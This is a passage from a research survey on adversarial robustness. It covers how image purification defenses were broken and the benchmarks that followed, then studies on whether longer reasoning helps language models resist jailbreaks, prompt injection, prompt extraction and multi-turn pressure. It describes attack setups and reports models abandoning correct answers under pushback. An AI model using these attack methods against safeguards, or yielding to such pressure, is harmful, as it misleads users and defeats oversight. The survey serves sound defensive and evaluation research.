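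The anti-adversary defense could never have worked, because it changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. Apart from rare rounding errors, the label stays the same. The confidence score becomes high almost everywhere, which gives score-based attacks little information to use. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that relies only on the predicted label, and reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defense. Adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier reduced it to 63.7% in both cases. The designers had also tried label-only attacks, but these barely worked, lowering accuracy from 88.0% on unaltered images to 86.0% with and without the defense.

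### A transfer test on unaltered images

SODEF replaces part of the network with a layer that solves a differential equation, chosen so that small disturbances should die out. Its evaluation included a transfer attack, which ran AutoAttack on the classifier without the new layer and gave the resulting images to the full defense. By default, however, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example or if the classifier already gets the image wrong.

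Suppose a classifier gets 85 of 100 ordinary images right, and AutoAttack fools it on 31 of those. The test set for the defense then contains 31 altered images and 69 originals. The defense will correctly classify nearly all of the 54 images that survived the attack, because they are unaltered. If it also recovers a few of the 31, its robust accuracy exceeds the undefended classifier's 54%, even if it offers no protection. Recovering some is easy because AutoAttack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves many images just past the decision boundary.

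In the re-test, SODEF's accuracy under this procedure was 60.9%. It fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging version of every image, even if that version had not fooled the original classifier. Without SODEF, accuracy was 53.9%. The difference is only 17 images in 1,000, which alone would be weak evidence that SODEF does harm. But Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later attacked SODEF using gradients through the whole defense and measured 49.28% accuracy, against 53.69% without it.

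The same default inflated the measured accuracy of contrastive reversal. Its accuracy was 67.0% on AutoAttack images made against the bare classifier, 63.9% when those images were saved properly, and 58.4% under an attack on the full defense.

Other tests failed for reasons familiar from earlier defenses. The closed-loop control paper argued that nobody could compute a gradient through the defense's loop. Croce and colleagues ignored the loop and attacked successfully using the gradient of the final pass, in which the network adds the finished corrections. The ADP paper used a stand-in for the defense's gradient (BPDA) although the real one was available, the same mistake as in the first test of Sabre. For AID-purifier and contrastive reversal, the adaptive attacks in the original papers did worse than attacks that ignored the defense, a sign that the adaptive attacks were flawed.

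Croce and colleagues suggested that a defender's extra computation might still be worthwhile if it forced the attacker to use even more.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a purifier called DiffPure. It first mixes the input x with random noise n,

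x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that ordinary and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. Enough noise therefore drowns out the attacker's change, but too much also erases the cat.

DiffPure was hard to test because computing an exact gradient through its dozens of denoising steps normally requires storing them all, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy, about five points above the best comparable network with adversarial training. They also ran extra checks that Croce and colleagues had recommended. When they made the denoising deterministic, accuracy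 fell to 39.86%, so about 31 points of the reported figure depended on randomness.

Later testers computed better gradients. Lee and Kim approximated the loop with fewer, larger denoising steps so that it fit in memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, calculated exact gradients by recomputing each intermediate image as needed, which roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also used exact gradients and fixed errors in earlier code for computing them.

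| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, treating the purifier as if it did nothing (Du and colleagues) | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method (Nie and colleagues) | 70.64% |
| Shortened loop (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% |
| Exact gradients, 50 purifications per image (Du and colleagues) | 42.75% |
| Exact gradients, majority vote of ten purifications (Kassis and colleagues) | 39.45% |
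| Exact gradients, attacker wins if any of ten purifications fails (Kassis and colleagues) | 17.19% |

Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier, for which the original claim was 71.29%. They tested 256 images, so their 39.45% result has a margin of error of about six points, and the three results between 39% and 47% therefore roughly agree.

BPDA had broken many earlier defenses, but the version in the top row relies on the purifier returning nearly the same image it received. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression roughly do this, but diffusion purifiers make large changes even to clean images.

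The bottom two rows differ because DiffPure gives different answers on different runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that testing each image once understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit it. The right figure depends on the threat model, because a spammer can retry freely, while a login system may block an attacker after ten attempts.

DiffPure does better than the other purifiers, and its accuracy of about 40% is a real gain over an ordinary classifier, which scores zero. But Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes that alter neighboring pixels together, limiting how different the picture looked to people instead of how much each pixel changed. Accuracy fell to about 3%, even with majority voting. Nie and colleagues had presented resistance to unforeseen kinds of change as a main advantage of DiffPure over adversarial training.

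A longer loop did not help either. Du and colleagues tested a purifier that takes 1,500 steps per image. Its designers had reported 54.90% accuracy under attack using BPDA. When Du and colleagues used exact gradients to attack a version with smoother internal functions, its accuracy was only 6.08%.

These defenses do make attacks slow. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier with only nine steps that processed 16 images a day on each A100, a data-center chip. People testing the defenses face the same delay, which is why so many of the results rest on a few hundred images.

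In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) report up to 88.57% robust accuracy for a purifier that combines denoising at several noise levels, but their main test approximated the gradient. When they attacked the full loop on 128 images, one version fell from 88.27% to 71.09%, while a hybrid that also models typical adversarial changes kept 87.50%. The hybrid's result would be far better than adversarial training, but the full-loop test used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found much weaker than PGD against DiffPure (63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, 46.84% under PGD).

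### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, is a case where extra computation does bring a proof. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the noisy copies of the original and the altered image are nearly the same collection, so the vote cannot shift by much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the label stays the same for every change smaller than

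R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. R is the straight-line distance between two images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it only ensures that the label won't change, and that label may be wrong.

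The defender doesn't know p_A exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and every noisy copy gets the same label. After 100 copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives R = 0.75. After 100,000 copies, the lower bound is 0.99993 and R = 1.9. More computation therefore increases provable robustness, but here a thousand times as much computation multiplies the radius by only about 2.5. According to *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020), about 100 copies may be enough to predict a label, while certifying it takes about 100,000, so even an uncertified prediction takes about 100 times the usual computation.

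Adding more noise also increases R, but *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The same R also guarantees less per pixel as images get larger. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount moves it about 55 times that amount in straight-line distance, so R = 1.9 guarantees safety only against changes of up to about 9/255 per pixel. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that limit falls to little more than 1/255. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that other kinds of noise cannot fundamentally avoid this problem for per-pixel limits.

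### How far the comparison with reasoning goes

In reasoning models, as in test-time defenses, the attacker's input enters the extra computation. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack on DiffPure makes the diffusion model itself produce adversarial images. A reasoning chain also starts from a prompt containing the attacker's text, so an attacker may be able to influence the reasoning as well as the answer. Attacks on both kinds of system are slow and unreliable because the computation is long and partly random, and this can be mistaken for robustness. Both should also be compared with the same model without the extra computation, because that comparison revealed the weakness of SODEF and the anti-adversary defense.

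However, there is good reason to expect more from reasoning than from image purifiers. Purifiers optimize a substitute goal, such as agreement between two altered copies, that an attacker can satisfy while keeping the wrong label. A reasoning chain can address the actual question, for instance by identifying that an instruction came from a web page and not from the user. Reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas a single DiffPure purification lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.10% to 89.00% in tests by Du and colleagues. The failure of image purifiers is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning fails too, but it is strong evidence that the usual tests can miss such a failure.

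The tools that revealed the weaknesses of purification defenses don't work well on reasoning models. Smoothing's guarantee needs a distance between inputs, and text has no natural one. Exact gradients, which settled most of the argument about DiffPure, require every step of the loop to be differentiable, but a reasoning chain consists of discrete tokens.

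## The evaluation rules that followed

The broken defenses led to written advice on testing, then to a fixed attack that anyone could run, and finally to a public leaderboard built on that attack.

### The 2019 checklist

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned their advice into a checklist. They included each item because they knew of a real evaluation whose flaw it would have revealed. Breaking any of the following rules, they thought, could invalidate a claim of robustness completely:

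- State a precise threat model, in which the attacker knows how the defense works.
- Run adaptive attacks on the full defense, with a loss that suits it.
- Release the code and the trained network.
- Report accuracy on unaltered inputs.
- Run sanity tests, for example to confirm that an attack with many steps beats one with a single step.
- Describe every attack and its settings.

A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from queries. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they observe. Attackers must also stay within the threat model that the defense claims. An attack outside it may show that the defense has little practical use, but doesn't refute the claim.

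The rule about code saves a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them.

The checklist also covers how to combine several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker using both leaves 0%. The tester should therefore count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

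Carlini and colleagues warned that the items on their list were "neither necessary nor sufficient", and their first item was a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Some readers still did. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) has an appendix with a short answer to each item. The answer on the threat model mostly lists what the defense lacks, such as a detector and a denoiser, and doesn't specify what the attacker wants or can do.

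### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defense. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

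1. PGD with an automatic step size and the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
2. The same version of PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels one at a time.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It uses no gradients and sends up to 5,000 queries per image.

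The best step size for PGD differs between networks, so testers normally have to find it by experiment. AutoAttack's version starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best image found so far.

The new loss is for networks that are extremely confident. With Z for the logits, y for the correct label, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest logits, its basic form is

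DLR = −( Z_y − [largest Zᵢ with i ≠ y] ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

Suppose the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2. The DLR (difference of logits ratio) is then −4/8 = −0.5. If a defense multiplies every logit by 1,000, the predicted label and the DLR stay the same, but the runner-up's probability falls from about 2% to e⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities of the wrong labels, so it also becomes zero, and PGD can't use it to change the image. One published defense had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images, 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack, and 41.16% under the DLR attack.

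AutoAttack needs no tuning because it adjusts its step size automatically, and Croce and Hein fixed every other setting in advance. They tested it on 49 networks without random components, and it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts.

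Using a variety of attacks also mattered. One defense kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack but 0% under the second. Croce and Hein still proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses.

### RobustBench and its exclusions

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They test submitted networks themselves, and within each ranking they apply the same limit on how much an attack may change an input. If another attack reduces a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also lists the lower figure and uses it to rank the network.

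Defenses have made real progress, and a common test, RobustBench, makes it possible to see how much. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 entry had 73.71% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. That entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The original adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, and an ordinary network has zero. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%. The leading entries still use adversarial training, but with larger networks and far more images, including 300 million synthetic ones for the top CIFAR-10 entry.

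To keep that test reliable, RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier:

- **Classifiers with zero gradients**, such as those that round their inputs. Gradient-based attacks fail on them, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker. BPDA can help, but somebody has to choose a stand-in for each defense, which makes it hard to standardize.
- **Randomized classifiers.** The same image may get the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Randomness also makes gradient estimates noisy, and averaging over many runs does not always fix this.
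- **Classifiers that run an optimization loop on each input.** Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive, and attackers usually need losses designed by hand.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that defenses with these features often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them if somebody develops a reliable standard test. Croce and colleagues later studied nine test-time defenses and worried that the exclusions might hold back useful work, but they couldn't offer a standard test because the most effective attack varied by defense. An idea that has failed before may still work. Zhang and colleagues point out that adversarial training revived an approach that researchers had wrongly dismissed.

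All three exclusions would cause problems for a reasoning model. Its input is text, which cannot be changed by the tiny amounts that a gradient describes. It usually picks tokens partly at random, although a tester can turn this off by always taking the most likely one. An attacker cannot compute an ordinary gradient through the tokens of its reasoning chain, so the chain causes the same difficulty as an optimization loop, although it is not strictly one.

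Language models work in discrete steps because text is discrete, so a reasoning model lacks the features that make AutoAttack trustworthy on images. This is not evidence that reasoning merely hides weaknesses, because the discrete steps were not added to frustrate attackers. k-Winners-Take-All, by contrast, made its network's output jump for that purpose.

### Standard and tailored attacks

A standard attack makes results comparable and easy to repeat, and it prevents a defense's designers from choosing a weak test. However, it may work better against some defenses than others. Of the leaderboard's 99 CIFAR-10 entries, only four have a best-known accuracy more than one percentage point below the AutoAttack figure, and all four contain an unusual component. Researchers have not, however, attacked every entry equally hard.

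One of the four uses k-Winners-Take-All. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%. The other three add a component to an already robust network. Two add MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, and one adds SODEF, the test-time defense that solves a differential equation. The table also includes a MeanSparse entry for CIFAR-100.

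| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (top network) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (another network) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

With AutoAttack alone, every addition would have appeared to improve robustness, and the first would have set a new record. Under the tailored attacks, all four networks were less robust than the originals. For MeanSparse, the tailored attack was only AutoAttack's own PGD combined with BPDA. AutoAttack displays a warning about unreliable results when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, but the warning did not appear for any of the MeanSparse entries.

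Tailored attacks measure robustness more accurately, but the results depend on the skill and persistence of whoever designs them. Adaptive tests were rare in 2017 but nearly universal by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defenses they examined. The designers of all 13 had shared their code, publicly or on request. A reviewer can easily check that a paper includes an adaptive attack, but not whether its authors tried hard enough to break their own defense. Carlini and colleagues had warned that people who have spent months building a defense find it easy to believe that it works.

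A standard attack can be stronger than one tailored to the defense. On the version of ME-Net with adversarial training, the standard AutoAttack left 26.3% accuracy, while the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 32%, though the two teams may have tested different copies of the network. It therefore makes sense to run both and keep the lower figure. Tramèr and colleagues regard the standard results only as a sanity check and would put them in an appendix.

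### Which rules carry over to language models

Several rules apply to language models unchanged. The tester still has to state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, attack the whole system and describe the settings. The rule on secrets also applies to hidden reasoning chains, so a developer can rely on hiding the chain only if attackers cannot extract it. Other rules depend on features of images that text lacks.

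| Rule for images | Problem with language models | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each change to ε | A forbidden output is a failure whatever the input | Limit what the attacker can write, the number of tries or the computing budget |
| Count wrong labels | Answers are free text | Use goals that a program can check, or validate the judge |
| Report accuracy on unaltered images | There is no single task, and a model that refuses everything looks safe | Test a range of ordinary tasks and harmless requests |
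| Release the trained network | Developers keep many models private and update them without notice | Record the model version, test date and full settings |
| Run AutoAttack as a minimum | Automated search over text is much weaker | Run several kinds of attack, then tailor one |

The computing budget is the closest replacement for ε because it is a single number that a tester can raise gradually. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures an attacker's effort in arithmetic operations and uses this to compare three families of attack. The measure leaves out practical factors such as memory and delays, and it would also miss the time a person spends inventing an attack. The study did not include adaptive attacks on defenses, which would probably have found lower robustness. A budget makes attacks comparable but, unlike ε, doesn't keep the correct label from changing.

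Recording the test settings takes more care for language models than for image models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists choices that vary between studies and often go unreported, including how the software splits text into tokens, how it formats a conversation, and how precisely it stores the model's weights. Two teams can therefore get different results from what is nominally the same model.

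Researchers have made several attempts at a counterpart to RobustBench. According to *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, JailbreakBench collects known jailbreaks and standardizes the threat model and scoring, while HarmBench compares 18 attack methods from 12 papers. HarmBench's creators found that no attack or defense was consistently effective, so a ranking based on any single attack could be misleading. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, still describes the field's tests as fragmented and often lacking standard benchmarks.

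The industry consortium MLCommons published a more complete procedure, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, in October 2026. It compares each system's results with and without jailbreaks and fixes every step of the evaluation, so that differences in method are less likely to be mistaken for differences in robustness. However, a fixed procedure cannot adapt to a new defense, so a good score doesn't show how well the system would withstand an attack tailored to its defense.

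## Evidence that longer reasoning makes models harder to attack

A developer can make a reasoning model think for longer without retraining it, so the basic test of the claim is to attack the same model at several levels of inference-time compute and compare the results. Zaremba and colleagues did this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and published their findings in January 2025.

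The researchers gave the models no adversarial training for the tasks. Except in the image tests, they also added no prompts telling the models to watch for attacks. They only asked for more reasoning, as a user might for a hard math problem.

In most experiments, the researchers varied both the model's compute and the attacker's effort, and recorded how often the attacker succeeded at each combination. Effort could mean the length of a text or the number of tries, depending on the attack. Varying both shows whether an attacker can cancel out the benefit of extra reasoning by working harder.

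The experiments repeatedly use two attacks. The static attack is a long text that the researchers prepared in advance and used on every model. In the adaptive attack, a second language model writes an attack, receives a description of how the target responded, and tries again, up to 25 times.

### Tasks with an exact rule

Each prompt in the arithmetic tests contained an instruction to ignore everything inside a marked span of text, which the attacker controlled, and then a math problem. The attacker tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. A program can check whether the attack worked.

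Longer attack texts worked better, but at any given length the success rate tended toward zero as the model used more compute. More compute also helped the model resist the adaptive attacker.

In some cases, attacks succeeded more often as the model reasoned longer, then less often. Zaremba and colleagues believe that a model needs a minimum of compute to do what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the answer to a hard problem multiplied by seven, for example, the model must first be able to solve the problem. With much more reasoning, the model ignored the attacker. A tester who compared only small amounts of reasoning could conclude that reasoning makes a model easier to attack.

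The prompt injection test used factual questions that models find hard to answer from memory. The model received a web page containing both the answer and injected instructions to output a particular word instead. More compute reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. In a harder version, where the model read a series of search results with the attack in the last one, the success rate approached zero above a certain level of compute. The test increased the attacker's effort only by adding more injections to the page, so it does not show how the models would handle instructions refined against them.

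### Misuse prompts

The results for jailbreaks were mixed. StrongREJECT is a benchmark of forbidden requests and known jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 of its requests with 35 jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the responses, which imitates an attacker who already knows the three or four jailbreaks that work best on it. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with compute.

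Those 35 jailbreaks are a static attack. When the adaptive attacker wrote its own jailbreaks, extra compute made little difference, and the attacker succeeded within a few tries at every compute level. For an image defense, success against static attacks and failure against adaptive ones would be a familiar warning sign. Zaremba and colleagues instead blame the grading, because many of the requests concern information that is harmless in some contexts, and the benchmark's grader counted answers as successful attacks even when OpenAI's policies allow them.

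Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They tested an unambiguous rule from OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave, and let the attacker write any text, as with the misuse prompts. More compute did help the model resist these attacks. But the two tests differ in more than their ambiguity, so this does not prove that grading caused the whole problem.

### Forty human attackers

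Zaremba and colleagues also recruited 40 red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, to write jailbreaks for o1-preview at five levels of compute. The levels came in random order, and the red-teamers did not know which one they were attacking. They continued until they had 20 successful jailbreaks for each level. The researchers then tried each jailbreak on the other four levels, so they tested every level with 80 jailbreaks written for the others.

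| Compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred jailbreaks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

For the transferred jailbreaks, the lowest and highest levels differ by 17 percentage points, or about 2.5 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance. The top three levels differ by at most two points. With only 80 jailbreaks per level, the standard error of such a difference is about six points, so the test cannot distinguish these levels. It shows that the lowest level is less robust, but not that robustness keeps rising across the top three.

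The design may also exaggerate the difference. Level 1 faced jailbreaks written for levels 2 to 5, while level 5 faced those written for levels 1 to 4. If it takes a stronger jailbreak to beat a model that reasons more, level 1 faced a stronger set than level 5.

The attempt counts avoid this problem, but each average comes from only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same independent chance of success, the gap between 11.0 and 22.6 would be about two standard errors, and the increase from 15.9 to 22.6 only about one. Even at the highest level, red-teamers succeeded about once every 23 attempts.

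### Why reasoning might help

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must separate the parts of its input so that it can tell instructions from data. There must be a specification of what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts. The model must know this specification. Finally, it must apply the specification to each case, including cases unlike any in its training.

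They claim that extra reasoning helps only with the last condition. They compare the model to a judge and the specification to the law. More time to think can improve a judge's rulings, but it does not fix a badly written law. Their results fit this claim. Reasoning helped the models apply the exact rule in the arithmetic prompts, but for many of the misuse prompts, it was unclear what the rule required.

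One objection is that extra compute improves a model's performance in general, so the greater robustness may only reflect greater ability. Zaremba and colleagues reply that greater ability has not usually made models more robust. On earlier jailbreak benchmarks, models given more compute in their initial training tended to be less robust.

A training method that OpenAI had published a month earlier addresses the third condition, knowledge of the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

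1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and have the model answer, so that its reasoning chains refer to the rules. Another model that can see the rules filters the results.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains. To produce the same reasoning, it now has to learn the rules themselves.
4. Improve the reasoning further with reinforcement learning, in which a model that can see the rules scores the answers.

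Older methods used written rules only to label good and bad answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. In a sample reasoning chain, o1 decodes a forbidden request that a user disguised with a simple cipher, recognizes the trick, goes through the relevant policy and refuses.

OpenAI found that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. However, these models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning at inference time.

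OpenAI used this method on its o-series models, so the models that Zaremba and colleagues tested had already received safety training, even though the experiments included no adversarial training. For the misuse prompts, the researchers relied on what the models had already learned about OpenAI's policies.

### Open models with hidden reasoning

Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning chain directly, with limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a chain reached the limit, they inserted a marker that ended it and prompted the model for its final answer. When a model was about to stop early, they added a word that made it continue. In this part of the study, they judged only the final answers, as if the attacker could not see the reasoning.

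For prompt injection, each test case contained a main instruction, some data, and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with a limit of 100 tokens and about 75% of the time with a limit of 16,000. The researchers also tested prompt extraction, in which a user tries to get the model to reveal a secret from its instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret in about 60% of cases at the lowest limit and 80% at the highest.

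Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to their prompts, which told the models not to follow other instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and apply this rule, the same mechanism that Zaremba and colleagues propose. Longer reasoning again had no clear benefit against harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

These attacks were static, and about a quarter of the injections worked on QwQ-32B even with 16,000 reasoning tokens. Part of the improvement may come from the low starting point, because a limit of 100 tokens can interrupt a model in the middle of a thought. The results reverse if an attacker can exploit the reasoning chain.

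In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, and sampled 32 answers to each with thinking on and 32 with it off. For 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, thinking did not change whether the majority of answers complied or refused. Where it did, no model improved on both types of prompt. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Forcing the models to keep thinking past the point where they would normally stop made little further difference.

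However, reasoning helped GPT-OSS-20B considerably when the harm was hard to notice. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful meaning becomes clear only when the model combines pieces of a long text. The model responded safely 7% of the time at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 76% at high. Failures to recognize the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. This directly supports the proposed mechanism, since the model had to work out what the request meant before it could apply any rule. But Ri and colleagues found that more thinking also makes this model refuse more harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from general caution.

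### Images and training data

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images. Other researchers had altered 200 photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. With more compute, o1's accuracy on them rose from about 54% to 60%, a gain of roughly 12 photographs. Accuracy on the unaltered versions also rose by a few points, so some of the gain may come from o1 classifying images better in general. The altered photographs were a static attack not designed for o1, and about 40% of them still fooled o1 at the highest level of compute.

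*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this weak result. Its "robustness from inference compute hypothesis" is that extra compute helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. The model can then use the familiar parts to understand an unfamiliar input and apply its rules. If the altered pixels have distorted what the model perceives, more reasoning only builds on the mistake.

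If the hypothesis is right, adversarial training should make extra compute more useful. To test this, McDonald and colleagues used three related models that answer questions about images: LLaVA, with no adversarial training; FARE, with a little; and Delta2, with a lot. They also tested two much larger models with no added adversarial training. Each model classified the 200 Bard photographs twice, once immediately and once after up to 500 tokens of reasoning.

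| Model | Altered photos, no reasoning | Altered photos, with reasoning | Unaltered photos, no reasoning | Unaltered photos, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 38.0% | 44.5% | 69.5% | 82.0% |
| FARE | 56.0% | 65.5% | 61.5% | 71.0% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 73.0% | 62.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 27.0% | 27.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 13.0% | 18.0% | 57.0% | 67.5% |

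The first three models chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000, so the groups are not directly comparable. On the altered photographs, only FARE's and Delta2's gains passed a strict test of statistical significance. But LLaVA also gained 6.5 points, and the difference between that and Delta2's 11 points could be due to chance, which weakens the support for the hypothesis. The large models gained only 0.5 and 5 points, which fits the hypothesis better and suggests that size alone does not make reasoning useful here.

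In a second experiment, McDonald and colleagues used white-box PGD attacks, with a limit of 64/255, to make the models misdescribe an object. They told each model to trust an accurate written description over the image, and increased compute by repeating the description up to five times. Fooling Delta2 took an average of 25.4 steps without this instruction, 50.8 with one copy of the description, and 63.2 with five. For LLaVA, the average rose only from 6.2 to 7.4.

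Delta2 clearly benefited more, but most of its gain came from adding the instruction at all. The further increase from 50.8 to 63.2 is about one standard error. Repeating a sentence that describes the object is also a poor substitute for reasoning, so this experiment is better evidence that a clear rule helps than that longer reasoning does.

The most relevant test used InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved its accuracy on the altered photographs only after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. In one example, the adversarially trained version mentioned a weevil's characteristic snout 28 times while reasoning. The original version mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

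For images, longer reasoning therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it. If so, longer reasoning loses some of its appeal, because developers would still have to anticipate the kind of attack during training. McDonald and colleagues tested only attacks through images, so how far the hypothesis applies to text remains an open question.

### Pressure over several turns

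Models also have to withstand users who keep pushing them to abandon a correct answer. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared nine reasoning models with GPT-4o, an older model without built-in reasoning. Whenever a model answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers challenged it with eight prepared replies in random order. Some replies expressed doubt, while others claimed expertise or proposed a wrong answer.

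GPT-4o averaged 91.3% accuracy after the challenges. Seven of the reasoning models averaged between 95% and 99%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 89.9% and Claude 4.5 86.3%. Li and colleagues also used a score that penalizes early mistakes more heavily. On this measure, eight of the nine reasoning models did significantly better than GPT-4o, although the differences were modest. The exception, Claude 4.5, changed its answer at least once on 347 of the 664 questions it had initially answered correctly, while GPT-OSS-120B did so on 30 of 621. Proposing a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model.

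This is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because Li and colleagues did not vary how long any model reasoned, and newer models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways. The reasoning models also differed more from one another than most of them did from GPT-4o, so other parts of their training probably mattered a lot.

### Results on 2026 models

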